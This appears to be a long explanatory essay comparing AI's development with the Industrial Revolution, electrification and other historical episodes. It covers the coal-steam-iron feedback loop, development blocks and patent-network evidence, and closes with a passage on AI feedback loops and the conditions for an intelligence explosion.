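# Industrialisation and other historical models for the development of AI

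## What industrialisation was, and what it means to compare AI with it

Industrialisation is the shift from an economy that relies on hands, animals, wood, wind and water to one that makes most of its goods with powered machines and gets most of its energy from fossil fuels. Britain industrialised first, between about 1760 and 1850, in what historians call the Industrial Revolution. A second wave, based on steel, electricity and chemicals, took place in several countries between about 1870 and 1914. People trying to predict what artificial intelligence (AI) will do often reason from these episodes, and from later ones such as the building of the atomic bomb.

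### The two industrial revolutions

People invented important things long before 1760, but those inventions did little to make whole societies richer. In *Long Term Growth and Technological Change*, the economic historian Joel Mokyr attributes earlier growth more to better institutions, and points to the gains from busier markets, where people could specialise in what they did best.

In Britain, industrialisation began in the cotton industry. James Hargreaves's spinning jenny of about 1764 let one worker spin several threads at once. Richard Arkwright's water frame (1769) moved spinning into mills with water wheels, and in 1785 Edmund Cartwright patented a power loom. James Watt's steam engine, patented in 1769, burned far less coal than earlier engines. Henry Cort's puddling process of 1784 let ironmasters make wrought iron with coal instead of charcoal. By 1830, steam trains were carrying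 passengers between Liverpool and Manchester.

Merchants and Mechanics' *The Industrial Revolution* (2018), a digest of an essay by Mokyr, calls the usual dates of the Industrial Revolution somewhat arbitrary because they leave out Thomas Newcomen's steam engine (1712) and John Kay's flying shuttle (1733), a device that sped up weaving. The choice of dates affects any estimate, based on history, of how long a technological revolution takes. For steam, the estimate is 57 years longer if it starts with Newcomen rather than Watt. Some historians would drop the term "Industrial Revolution" altogether. Mokyr, in *Editor's Introduction*, reports growing complaints that it is "a concept too many", though he defends it as a useful abstraction.

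The second wave brought different technologies. People had long known how to make steel, but not cheaply, and the encyclopedia entry *Industrial Revolution, Second* credits Henry Bessemer's converter of 1856 with solving that problem. Alexander Graham Bell patented the telephone in 1876. Thomas Edison demonstrated a practical light bulb in 1879 and opened a power station in New York in 1882. Carl Benz patented a petrol car in 1886. In 1913 a German plant began making ammonia, the basis of artificial fertiliser, from nitrogen in the air.

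Science and industry now advanced each other. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Second Industrial Revolution* (2017) gives the example of Lord Kelvin, who developed new physics by studying a commercial problem, the distortion of messages in the transatlantic telegraph cable. Britain also lost its lead in growth. German industry grew twice as fast as British industry between 1871 and 1900, according to another encyclopedia entry, also titled *The Second Industrial Revolution*.

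### Some terms

A general-purpose technology is one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions in the fields that use it. Electricity is the standard example. It ran lamps, trams and machine tools, its price fell for decades, and industries such as aluminium smelting grew up around it.

Plenty of important inventions fall short of this. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) give the example of the light bulb in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*. Output per hour grows faster while people are adopting it. Once everyone has it, output per hour stays at its higher level, but growth returns to its old rate. If an invention like this raises output per hour by 5% over ten years, it adds about half a percentage point to growth in each of those years and nothing afterwards.

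A complement is something that makes another thing more valuable, as rails do for locomotives. Where several technologies each make the others cheaper, better or more useful, they form a technology cluster. The telegraph let railway companies run more trains safely on a single track, and the railways gave telegraph companies a cleared route for their wires and a large customer. (The Swedish economist Erik Dahmén used the term "development block" for a cluster together with the infrastructure and institutions it needs.)

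Diffusion is how far a technology has spread among its possible users and how intensively they use it. It can lag far behind invention. Cartwright patented his loom in 1785, yet *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) describes hand-loom weavers in Manchester still competing with machines in the mid-nineteenth century.

### What people compare AI with

At the end of 2026, the leading AI systems are models that learn from enormous amounts of text, code and images and then work as agents, carrying out tasks of many steps with little supervision. They often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. They have solved some of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and they write most of the code and do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. More than a billion people use AI. Methods for controlling these systems remain imperfect.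 Much of the economy is still physical work, such as cutting hair or calming a toddler, two of Kishtainy's examples.

What one can learn from history about the development of AI depends on which episode one picks, and people's choice of episode usually correlates with the conclusion they draw.

People who expect AI to bring great gains after a painful transition often compare it to the Industrial Revolution, which they see as having followed that course. Makrehchi (2025) draws this lesson from it in *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, and adds that who benefits depends more on institutions than on the machines.

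The comparison with electrification appeals to people who think AI will reach every industry, but slowly. Kishtainy, in the International Monetary Fund's magazine, groups AI with steam, electricity and computing, and concludes that its full effect will come only after firms and whole economies have reorganised, though this may take less time than it did with steam.

Investors and their critics compare AI with the railways, which left the country with track although speculators lost fortunes on them. The implied lesson is that data centres may prove useful even if their investors do not get their money back.

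Those who see AI as a continuation of earlier technological change compare it with computing. Makrehchi traces computing from the personal computer through the internet to the mobile phone, and on that basis expects AI to have a few dominant producers, very many users and falling prices.

Officials who want the state to drive AI development are drawn to the example of the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. The White House invoked the project in November 2025 when it launched the Genesis Mission, a federal programme to use AI in science.

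Comparing AI to the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union presents AI as a contest that one country wins. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made this comparison.

Nuclear technology also serves as a model for the dangers of AI. Makrehchi compares the two because some failures would be catastrophic and irreversible, but notes that a bomb needs rare materials, while a trained model can be copied. In February 2026, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed a body for AI like the International Atomic Energy Agency, as Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026) reported.

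Seven months later Altman told the United Nations Security Council that AI could resemble a new Renaissance of "creativity and discovery" or a new Industrial Revolution of "upheaval and disarray". Christopher Koopman (2026), in *Sam Altman says we need another Renaissance*, replied that Altman had the comparison backwards. An English builder's daily wage bought less food in 1600 than in 1475, whereas the Industrial Revolution began the largest improvement in living conditions on record. Around 1800 one English child in three died before the age of five, and today about one in 200 does. Koopman is mainly arguing against regulation, which he thinks would hand AI to a few patrons, as art once belonged to princes.

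The two men are describing different periods. Koopman's mortality figures span more than two centuries, a period that includes vaccines, sewers and antibiotics, and his heroes, the Wright brothers, flew in 1903. Altman's phrase describes the decades in which people lived through the change. Both descriptions could be accurate, so the dispute cannot settle what AI will do in the next ten years. Altman has also used the same episode to argue for calm. NE Herald's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman says AI will reshape jobs* quotes him as saying that people who panicked about jobs during the Industrial Revolution were "shockingly wrong".

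A further camp thinks that steam is the wrong place to look. Fang, Tao and Li (2025), in *Closer to Language than Steam*, liken AI to writing and printing, because it works on symbols and knowledge where the steam engine replaced muscle. They put the idea into a formula for the output of mental work:

$$P = A\,C^{\alpha}K^{\beta}E^{\gamma}, \qquad \alpha+\beta+\gamma=1$$

Here $C$ is people's mental capacity, $K$ the knowledge available to them, $E$ their effort, and $A$ a constant for everything else. Writing and printing raised $K$. On this account, AI multiplies $C$ by $\eta_C$ and $E$ by $\eta_E$, so output rises by a factor of $\eta_C^{\alpha}\eta_E^{\gamma}$. If all three exponents are one third and AI multiplies both capacity and effort by ten, output rises by a factor of about 4.6 rather than ten, because knowledge has not grown. Fang and his co-authors call the change a revolution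 once this factor passes some threshold, but they give no values for the threshold or the multipliers. The formula makes their comparison clear but is not evidence that it is correct.

### When an analogy is a good argument

Some scholars, including the historian Adam Tooze, object to historical comparisons for AI in general. Philosophers of science have mostly asked instead what separates good analogies from bad ones.

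Mary Hesse, a British philosopher, set analogies out in two columns, one for the familiar case and one for the case in question. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* illustrates this with Thomas Reid's 1785 argument about life on Mars. Earth and Mars both orbit the sun, turn on an axis and have at least one moon. Earth supports life, so Mars may too. Hesse called the known similarities the positive analogy and the known differences the negative analogy. The neutral analogy consists of features of the familiar case that nobody has yet confirmed or ruled out in the other. Every prediction comes from the neutral analogy, and it can fail. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* cites Niels Bohr's model of the atom, which succeeded for hydrogen but failed for atoms with more than one electron.

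An extra likeness can weaken an analogy, so the comparison with the most likenesses isn't necessarily the most reliable. In the Stanford entry's example, microbes living in frozen Antarctic lakes suggest that simple organisms might live on Mars. Mars today is more like Antarctica than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was, but the ancient planet was more likely to support life because cold, the extra likeness, hinders it.

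Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as the same system of relations holding among different things, whether or not the things are similar. A comparison of AI with industrialisation can therefore match data centres to railways, even though the two look different.

Hesse therefore required a causal link, within the familiar case, between the shared features and the predicted feature. In 2010 Paul Bartha, a Canadian philosopher, loosened this into two requirements. First, the similarities must have a clear connection to the conclusion in the familiar case, causal or otherwise. Second, there must be reason to think that the same kind of connection could hold in the new case, with no known difference that would prevent it. Bartha's version allows arguments like Benjamin Franklin's. In 1749 Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shared with laboratory electricity, knew of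 no cause that tied them together, and still guessed correctly that pointed metal rods would attract lightning. Franklin could propose an experiment to test his guess, but nobody can rerun the nineteenth century, so a comparison between AI and industrialisation depends much more on the mechanism that links the shared features to the prediction.

Applied to history, Bartha's demands come down to four steps:

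1. Name the mechanism that is supposed to carry over.
2. Check that it really worked that way in the past.
3. Check that its parts exist for AI.
4. Name the difference that would break it.

This checklist cannot settle by itself whether a comparison is sound. The philosopher John Norton argues that no general rule for analogies will ever work, because whether each one holds depends on facts specific to the case. The steps mainly help to identify which facts to look for. The Stanford entry distinguishes arguments that make a conclusion probable from those that make it worth investigating, and a comparison with a single historical case will usually do only the latter, even if it passes the checklist.

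### "AI is the new electricity"

The computer scientist Andrew Ng popularised the slogan "AI is the new electricity" in the 2010s. The slogan leaves open how the two are alike. The most charitable interpretation is that AI, like electricity, is a general-purpose technology. Most industries bought electricity, it kept getting cheaper, and its users invented things that relied on it, so productivity kept growing for longer than it would have from the light bulb alone.

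That broadly did happen, though after a delay of decades. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005) rank electricity and information technology as perhaps the two most important technologies of this kind, and find that electrification spread more widely through the American economy than computing had by the time they wrote.

*Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?* (Calvino, Haerle and Liu, 2025), a study for the OECD, concludes from early evidence that AI systems that generate text and images appear to have all the defining features of a general purpose technology: they are pervasive, they keep improving and they spawn innovation. By late 2026 the improvement is clear. The inventions that other industries build around AI take longer to appear, and *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) still calls the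 effect on labour productivity uncertain.

Unlike electricity, AI already does part of the research that produces its successors, and this difference could invalidate the comparison. Baily and his co-authors have a separate class for inventions that improve the process of inventing, such as the microscope, and AI may belong there as well. Makrehchi proposes a more precise criterion, that the historical pattern no longer applies if systems materially improve their own training without human oversight. People still supervise that work at the leading companies, but AI does a growing share of it.

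So the sentence gives decent support to the forecast that AI will reach most industries and that much of its value will come from what those industries invent around it. It gives very little support to the claim, which people often add, that all this will take forty years because electricity did.

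## How coal, steam engines and iron helped one another grow

Electricity owed much of its value to what other industries invented around it. In the Industrial Revolution, coal mines, ironworks and engine builders supported one another in a similar way. Each made something the other two needed, so an improvement in one could make its own inputs cheaper years later. Few historians doubt that this loop existed, but it is much less clear how quickly it worked and how much of Britain's growth it explains.

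### From flooded mines to railways

The link between coal and steam engines began with flooded mines. As London grew, its firewood came from further and further away, and the real price of wood fuel there tripled between 1550 and 1700. Londoners switched to coal, and miners dug deeper to supply it. According to *The Triumvirate*, an essay on the history of steam, the deepest British pits reached 50 metres by the end of the seventeenth century and 200 metres by 1765. Deep pits flood, and Thomas Newcomen's steam engine of 1712 pumped the water out. At Griff Colliery, near Coventry, raising water with horses cost £900 a year. With a Newcomen engine it cost less than £150, not counting the price of the engine. As the shallow seams ran out, the pumps probably did more to keep the price of coal from rising than to lower it.

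The early engines burned enormous amounts of coal, which helps explain why they caught on in Britain. The physics behind them came from Italy, Germany and France, but *The British Industrial Revolution in Global Perspective* (Allen, 2010) argues that only Britain could use the engine profitably on a large scale, because it had the most mines to drain and the cheapest fuel at the pithead. Some historians go further and claim that a Newcomen engine was profitable only at a coal mine. That seems exaggerated, since tin mines in Cornwall, which has no coal, ran a few in the early 1700s.

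Ironmasters smelted ore with charcoal, and a typical blast furnace needed about six square miles of managed woodland to make 300 tons of iron a year. They could not replace the charcoal with raw coal, because its sulphur spoiled the iron. In 1708 Abraham Darby leased a derelict furnace at Coalbrookdale, in Shropshire, and fired it with coke, which is coal baked until most of the impurities have gone. Darby had several advantages over those who had tried before. He had built malt mills as an apprentice, and maltsters already used coke. The local coal was low in sulphur. He also wanted to cast pots, and the extra silicon in coke-smelted iron, a defect for most purposes, helped the metal run into the mould.

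Other ironmasters took four decades to follow him, and *The Triumvirate* finds no technical advance that would explain the timing. Swedish and Russian imports had kept iron prices low, so there was little reason to risk money on new furnaces. The loop needed a push from outside, which came in 1747 when Sweden restricted its iron output. Prices in Britain rose, and investors built new ironworks that used coke. By the 1790s charcoal accounted for only a tenth of British smelting.

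Coke can also bear more weight than charcoal without crumbling, so ironmasters could build taller furnaces. But turning brittle cast iron into tough wrought iron still took charcoal and a lot of hammering until Henry Cort's puddling process of 1784 let ironmasters do it with coal.

Cheaper iron improved the engines. Newcomen's first cylinders were brass, but the Coalbrookdale ironworks was casting whole cylinders in iron by 1722. In the early 1740s the works installed its own engine to pump water back up to the wheel that drove the furnace bellows, which allowed it to smelt through the dry summer months.

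James Watt's engine needed a closely fitting piston as well as cheap iron. No one could bore a large cylinder accurately enough until 1774, when the ironmaster John Wilkinson built a new boring machine, which he had designed for cannon. A 50-inch cylinder from his works was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling. In 1776 Wilkinson bought one of the first two Watt engines sold, to blow air into a blast furnace.

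Transport was the last link between coal, steam engines and iron. Collieries had long used horses to pull wagons along wooden rails, and Coalbrookdale began casting iron rails in 1767. Richard Trevithick's locomotive of 1804 could haul ten tons of iron but kept breaking the track, and heavy engines became practical only with wrought-iron rails in the 1820s. The Stockton and Darlington Railway opened in 1825, mainly to carry coal. By the early 1850s Britain had about 7,000 miles of track, which required iron to build and coal to operate.

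For most of the Industrial Revolution, though, coal travelled by ship, river, canal and road. Allen's *The Transportation Revolution and the English Coal Industry, 1695–1842* uses local coal prices to work out the cost of transporting it. Carriers became much more productive over the period, but this had surprisingly little effect on where people mined and burned coal. Railways probably added little to the feedback between coal, steam engines and iron before the 1840s.

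### How much coal an engine burned

Engineers measured progress by the coal an engine burned per horsepower-hour, the work needed to lift almost 900 tons of water one foot. In Newcomen's engine, steam filled a cylinder, a jet of cold water condensed it, and the weight of the atmosphere pushed the piston down into the vacuum. Each stroke cooled the cylinder, and the next charge of steam had to reheat it. Watt condensed the steam in a separate vessel, so the cylinder stayed hot.

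John Smeaton, the leading engineer of the time, tested one of Watt's engines. Merchants and Mechanics' *The Steam Engine* (2018) reports that it burned 8.8 pounds of coal, half as much as his own best Newcomen engine. Ordinary engines burned more, and *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (Crafts, 2004) puts Newcomen engines at about 30 pounds and Watt's at 12.5. Figures in William Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* support the Newcomen estimate. Smeaton surveyed fifteen engines around Newcastle in 1769, and their average works out at 30 to 33 pounds, depending on the assumed weight of a bushel of coal.

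| Engine | Pounds of coal per horsepower-hour | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Early Newcomen engine, 1727 | 44 | Allen |
| Typical Newcomen engine before Watt | about 30 | Crafts |
| Smeaton's best Newcomen engine | 17.6 | Merchants and Mechanics |
| Watt engine | 8.8 to 12.5 | Merchants and Mechanics; Crafts |
| Cornish engine, 1847 | 3 | Allen |

Coal use per unit of work fell by a factor of almost fifteen in 120 years. The last improvement came from Cornwall, where Trevithick and Arthur Woolf used high-pressure steam and let it expand in the cylinder. Cornish mines had to ship in their coal, so their owners cared more about saving fuel than Lancashire mill owners, who had a coalfield next door. From 1811 the mine owners paid for a monthly report on each engine's performance, which let every engineer in the county copy the best engines. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*,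 treats this as a case of collective invention, in which rivals share what they learn.

The steam engine got its start because coal was cheap, but much of its later efficiency came from efforts to save coal where it was expensive. The Cornish engine also ended the advantage that cheap coal had given Britain. Allen argues that once engines burned only 3 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour, the price of coal hardly mattered, and they were profitable almost anywhere in the world.

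### Development blocks

Coal, steam engines and iron are an example of what Erik Dahmén called a development block, a cluster of technologies together with its infrastructure and institutions. *Energy transitions in Europe* (Kander, Malanima and Warde, 2008) uses this idea to explain why countries moved from one fuel to another. Its account starts with a core innovation, such as the steam engine, which cannot do much without its complements.

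Market widening and market suction then follow. In market widening, the new product gets cheaper, so people buy more of it and some put it to new uses, as when mill owners took up an engine that Newcomen had built for mines. In market suction, growing use of the core product raises demand for its complements. Their suppliers usually cannot expand quickly, so the price of the scarce complement rises. That complement is now the bottleneck, and its high price rewards anyone who finds a way round it. If someone does, the price falls and growth can be rapid; otherwise the block stalls.

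Wrought iron fits this pattern. Coke made cast iron plentiful, the old forges could not keep up, and whoever solved the problem stood to make a fortune. (Cort did solve it, though he went bankrupt.)

Ocean steamships show that a bottleneck can last half a century even when everyone in the business knows what it is. A steamer crossed the Atlantic under continuous steam in 1838, but marine engines of the time burned about 10 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour. At that rate, a 1,000-horsepower ship on a fifteen-day voyage would use about 1,600 tons of coal, which took up space that could have held paying cargo. By 1870 engines burned about 2.5 pounds per horsepower-hour, or 400 tons for the same voyage. Even then, Crafts reports, steam paid only on voyages of up to about 3,500 miles. Routes from Britain to the Far East became viable by the 1890s, once shipbuilders also had cheap steel for lighter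 hulls.

Kander and her co-authors also point out that a successful block makes its parts hard to replace. Electric cars are almost as old as petrol cars, but once petrol had refineries, pipelines and filling stations, a rival had to compete with these as well as with the engine.

The idea is hard to use for prediction. A high price gives people a reason to look for a solution but doesn't guarantee that one exists, and a bottleneck is easy to identify once somebody has removed it. Nuvolari makes a similar objection to older histories of steam, which describe each solution as creating the next problem, as if the technology developed by its own logic. He gives more weight to who the engineers were and where they worked. The Cornish engine is good evidence for his view, since anyone in Britain could have worked on the same technical problem, but the people who bought expensive coal did most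 to solve it.

### Machine tools

Wilkinson's boring machine, which he built for guns and then used for engines, is an early case of what the American economic historian Nathan Rosenberg called technological convergence in 1963. Rosenberg studied machine tools, the powered machines that cut and shape metal, in the United States between 1840 and 1910. Guns, sewing machines, bicycles and cars are very different products, but their makers all had to turn, bore, drill, mill and grind metal to precise shapes, and they ran into the same problems with friction, heat and accuracy.

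A specialist firm could solve a problem for one industry and sell the solution to others. During the American Civil War, musket makers needed twist drills, and workers filed the drills' spiral grooves by hand. In 1862 Joseph Brown, of the Rhode Island firm Brown & Sharpe, designed a milling machine to cut the grooves. The machine was also good for cutting gears and many other awkward shapes, and the firm was soon selling it to makers of locks, tools and sewing machines. Bicycle makers later drove improvements in ball bearings and grinding, which the car industry adopted.

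Watchmaking was an earlier British example. After Christiaan Huygens invented the pendulum clock in 1656, demand for clocks and watches grew, and their makers developed machines to cut small, accurate gears. Southern Lancashire became a centre of the trade. Allen notes that Richard Arkwright employed clockmakers over five years when he designed his water frame, and that people called the gearing that drove its rollers "the clock work".

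Machine tools spread improvements more widely than the coal loop did, because a better lathe helped anyone who worked metal, including lathe makers, while cheaper coal helped those who burned it. Rosenberg's evidence consists of case histories, which show how solutions travelled between industries but cannot show how much growth resulted.

### How far a loop can run

Some simple arithmetic helps here. Suppose an improvement of size $x$ causes a further improvement $g$ times as large, which causes another $g$ times as large as that, and so on. If we simply add up the rounds, the total is

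$$x\,(1+g+g^2+g^3+\dots)=\frac{x}{1-g}\qquad\text{for } 0\le g<1.$$

With a first gain of 10% and $g=0.5$, the rounds add 10, 5, 2.5 and so on, and the total approaches 20%. With $g=0.9$ it approaches 100%. At $g=1$ every round adds as much as the last, and above 1 each adds more, so growth stops only when it meets an outside limit, such as a shortage of ore, workers or customers.

The result depends heavily on $g$ when $g$ is close to 1. Raising $g$ from 0.9 to 0.95 doubles the total from 100% to 200%, yet nobody could use eighteenth-century account books to distinguish between the two values. The gains would also arrive slowly. Coalbrookdale was casting engine cylinders by 1722 and installed its own engine about twenty years later. If each round took twenty years, a loop with $g=0.9$ would need two centuries to produce about 65 of its 100 percentage points.

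Savings on fuel alone also seem to have given a small $g$. If pumping fuel made up a tenth of the cost of mining coal, an engine that burned 10% less would make coal 1% cheaper to mine, so $g$ through this channel would be 0.1. The true figure may have been lower, because colliery engines often burned refuse coal that nobody would buy. If $g$ was ever near 1, it must have been because cheap coal and iron led people to invent new things, such as the locomotive.

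Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Combinatorial Model of World Economic History*, build a whole theory of the Industrial Revolution on invention of this kind. In their model, people make new goods by modifying an old one or by combining several, as the aeroplane combined the glider with the petrol engine. If $M_t$ is the number of different types of goods at time $t$, then

$$M_{t+1}-M_t=P\sum_{i=1}^{M_t}\alpha_i\binom{M_t}{i}.$$

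$\binom{M_t}{i}$ is the number of ways to choose $i$ goods out of $M_t$. The product $P\alpha_i$ is the chance that any one choice gives a new good worth having, and it falls as $i$ rises. In practice, the model allows combinations of at most four goods.

The number of combinations grows much faster than the number of goods. Fifty goods form 1,225 pairs and about 230,000 sets of four, while 100 goods form 4,950 pairs and about 3.9 million sets of four. Under the paper's own values for $\alpha_i$, doubling the goods from 50 to 100 makes invention about sixteen times faster. The same rule therefore produces a very long period in which little seems to happen, followed by an explosion. Koppl and his co-authors conclude that the Industrial Revolution needed no special cause. They argue that because people tinker and trade, a takeoff was bound to come eventually, and that its arrival in Britain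 was largely an accident. In their model, bad government, such as rulers who seize what inventors make, lowers $P$ and only delays the takeoff.

The model is a neat demonstration that a sudden takeoff does not require a sudden cause. As an account of what actually happened it has several weaknesses:

- The chance of success never falls. Every combination counts again in each period, including those that people have already tried, and good ideas never become harder to find.
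- Nobody has to do the work. A society with 1,000 goods would have over 41 billion sets of four to consider, but the number of people available to try them plays no part in the equation for new goods.
- Most of the acceleration comes from the sets of four. They account for about 85% of new goods when there are 50 goods and 93% when there are 100, and the paper offers no historical evidence for their success rate.
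- The fit to world output is less impressive than it looks. The modellers chose parameters to match the curve and fed in actual population figures, which themselves shoot up after 1800.

The equation also includes nothing to slow growth, so it predicts that growth will keep accelerating. Koppl and his co-authors are aware of the danger in this and recall that in 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues extended an accelerating curve of world population and found that it became infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth has instead been slowing since about 1970.

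### A test with patents

Between 1815 and the 1860s, British industry grew about 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points a year faster than French industry. A theory that Britain's lead was an accident cannot explain this difference. Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2024), in *Innovation Networks in the Industrial Revolution*, asked whether British industry grew faster because British inventors worked in fields where an advance did more to help other fields.

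Economists usually trace such spillovers through the earlier patents that a new patent cites, but inventors of the time did not have to cite anything. Rosenberger and his co-authors looked instead at what each inventor patented next. If people who patented pumps often had an earlier patent for steam engines, then work on engines had probably taught them something useful about pumps. For each pair of fields, they calculated

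$$\omega_{ij}=\frac{\text{pairs of successive patents that go from field } j \text{ to field } i}{\text{all pairs of successive patents that end in field } i}.$$

They had about 12,500 British and 11,000 French patents and matched the inventors by hand. To check the method, they applied it to American patents from 1970 to 2014, which do have citations. The resulting map was very similar to one based on citations, and the strength of the links in one accounted for 79% of the variation in the other. On the historical map, steam engines, railways and heating lie near the centre, while wigs, coffins and jewellery are at the edge.

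The 2024 version also tested whether fields influenced one another in the way the map showed. After a radical invention in one field, patenting rose over the next ten years in the fields that the map showed drawing on its knowledge, but not in the fields whose knowledge it drew on. This is better evidence than a correlation, because hardly anyone could have predicted exactly when such inventions would occur.

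British inventors worked closer to the centre, while French inventors put relatively more effort into consumer goods such as coffee, shoes and lamps. Rosenberger and his co-authors estimated that this difference explained about half of the gap in industrial growth. Steam engines contributed by far the most, followed by fuels, shipbuilding, pumps and metallurgy. These are the industries of the coal loop, so the finding looked like strong support for it.

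In the April version, Rosenberger, Hanlon and Hallmann (2026) keep the title and the patent map but change the explanation. They now ask why inventors chose their fields, and argue that Britons could learn a trade more easily, through apprenticeships, technical books and scientific societies. They estimate how hard it was to acquire the necessary knowledge in each field and country, then simulate two economies that differ only in this difficulty and in population.

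If Britain and France had been isolated from each other, Britain's growth advantage would have been about one percentage point a year for the first two decades. When the calculation includes French firms' access to British inventions, the advantage is about half a point at first and falls to 0.1 points after three decades.

The new version also splits the advantage into parts. Population alone would have put France well ahead, because it had twice as many potential inventors. Adding Britons' generally easier access to knowledge turns this into a British lead of about 0.3 points. The lead rises to about one point when the simulation includes Britons' especially good access to knowledge about technologies that many industries used, such as steam engines. It rises a little further because some of these technologies served industries on which consumers spent a lot. Adding the spillovers between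 fields barely changes Britain's early lead but shrinks it later, as further advances in its strongest fields become harder.

So steam is still important in the 2026 version, but mainly because so many industries could use it, and much less because work on steam engines taught people how to invent other things. That weakens the case for a loop of ideas. It is little evidence for or against the loop of materials, because the model doesn't include one. Its producers make goods from labour and technology, so cheaper coal never makes iron cheaper.

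The estimates also deserve some caution. They depend on the structure of the model, and the outside check on them is weak. Britain tends to score better in fields with more books in English than in French, but the number of books explains only about 4% of the variation. Within two years, the same authors also changed their view of the mechanism between versions, using much the same patents.

### The long life of water power

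Another doubt concerns timing. Crafts, drawing on earlier estimates of the power available to British industry, shows how long steam took to overtake the waterwheel:

| Year | Steam (horsepower) | Water (horsepower) |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 |

Steam power did not match water power until 1830, 118 years after Newcomen's engine and 61 years after Watt's patent. Most of the famous early cotton mills ran on water, and the steam engine at Coalbrookdale was used to keep a waterwheel turning. Water power more than doubled between 1760 and 1830 and was still growing in 1870. In the United States, steam did not overtake water until the 1860s.

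Steam power was also slow to get cheaper. For a textile mill near cheap coal, one steam horsepower cost about £20 a year in both 1800 and 1830. Cornwall already had high-pressure engines, but they became economical for mills only after a better boiler was invented in the early 1840s. Even in 1870, mining and cotton used almost half of all steam power, and farming hardly used any. Crafts concludes that steam added little to national productivity growth before 1830.

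This rules out the popular view that Watt's engine set off rapid growth within a few years, but coal, steam engines and iron could still have helped one another grow. *The Early Diffusion of the Steam Engine in Britain, 1700–1800* points out that a small early effect is compatible with a very large later one. Water power depended on suitable rivers, whereas a country with coal could keep adding engines. Between 1830 and 1870 Britain's steam power grew more than twelvefold, and the yearly cost of a steam horsepower in a textile mill fell from £20 to £8.

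## How algorithms, chips, electricity and robots feed AI's growth

Like coal, steam engines and iron, the technologies behind AI make one another cheaper and more useful. Pearl and Badgi draw this parallel in *AI Needs Its Complements* and expect AI to need complements such as energy infrastructure. Unlike steam engines, which could drain coal mines but couldn't design better steam engines, AI already does some of the research that improves AI.

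### The parts of the cluster

Algorithms are the methods developers use to train and run a model. A better algorithm gets the same performance from fewer calculations, so it has much the same effect as buying more chips. Researchers therefore often measure progress in "effective compute", a developer's computing capacity multiplied by the gains from better software.

Chip designers such as Nvidia determine how much calculation a chip can do for its price. Chip factories, or fabs, turn the designs into chips using machines from suppliers such as the Dutch firm ASML. Data centres house enough chips to train a model and run it for customers, and they need a large, steady supply of electricity. In return, AI supplies code, ideas for better algorithms and chips, and money. 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast* estimates that the leading companies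 multiply their compute by three or four each year, and their revenue by four or five.

Most of the figures in the table below come from 80,000 Hours or were collected in two studies from Forethought, a research institute in Oxford: *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) and *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025). Most of the figures describe the years up to 2025, and algorithms may be improving faster now.

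| Part | Recent pace | Time to add capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | Efficiency roughly triples each year | About three months to train a leading model, less to improve a finished one |
| Chip design | Computing per dollar doubles about every two years | Weeks to start making a new design, many months to make it in quantity |
| Chip factories | Number of AI chips made doubles about every year | Years |
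| Data centres | Leading companies' compute grows three- to fourfold a year | Months to a few years |
| Electricity | World output grows a few per cent a year | Often several years for a power plant or grid connection |
| Robots | Number in use took six years to double | One to two years for a new factory |

Data, the remaining part, has no single growth rate. AI companies can record how their own researchers work, and a computer can check much of the resulting code, so they have plenty of data for training models to do AI research. Data on chip engineering is more expensive to collect, because engineers often pass their skills from master to apprentice and run their experiments in the physical world. Data on physical work is even more expensive, which is one reason robots have improved more slowly than chatbots. Robots so far contribute little to the rest of the cluster. By 2025, manufacturers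 had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots.

### Three feedback loops

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine better than any human at intellectual work would also be better at designing machines, and that this would set off an "intelligence explosion". Davidson and colleagues split the idea into three feedback loops, according to what the AI improves.

In the software loop, AI finds better algorithms, which produce more capable AI, which finds still better algorithms. The main delay is training a new model, which takes about three months. In the chip technology loop, AI does the research of companies like Nvidia and ASML, and later models run on the better chips. A fab can start printing a new design within weeks but would need about a year to print as many chips as already exist. In the chip production loop, AI and robots mine the raw materials and build and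 run the fabs. This loop has the longest delay because a new fab takes years to build.

Davidson and colleagues expect the loops to start in this order, since software research is entirely virtual and fab construction involves almost every kind of physical work. They also estimate how far each loop could go before it neared physical limits. Better software might multiply effective compute by $10^{12}$, better chips by a further $10^6$, and more chips by $10^5$ with the energy available on Earth. The software figure is especially speculative. They assume the first human-level AI would take $10^{29}$ operations to train, compare this with about $10^{24}$ for a human's learning, and guess that software could become ten million times more efficient than the brain.

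### The condition for acceleration

Once AI does all the research, the software loop will speed up or slow down depending on how quickly good ideas get harder to find. Let $r$ be the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research doubles. If $C$ is all the research so far and $A$ is software efficiency, we can write

$$A\propto C^{\,r},\qquad \frac{dC}{dt}\propto A.$$

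Under the second relation, a company with a fixed stock of chips can run twice as many AI researchers if its software becomes twice as efficient. Together the two relations imply that each doubling of $A$ takes $2^{1/r-1}$ times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if $r$ is above 1 and slows if it is below 1.

Davidson and colleagues cite two estimates. One, by Davidson and Houlden, is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The other, by the research group Epoch AI, runs from 0.8 to 3.5 across several areas of software. The formula shows how much hangs on where in these ranges the truth lies:

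| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times | about 18,000 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 times | 25 |
| 1 | the same | 10 |
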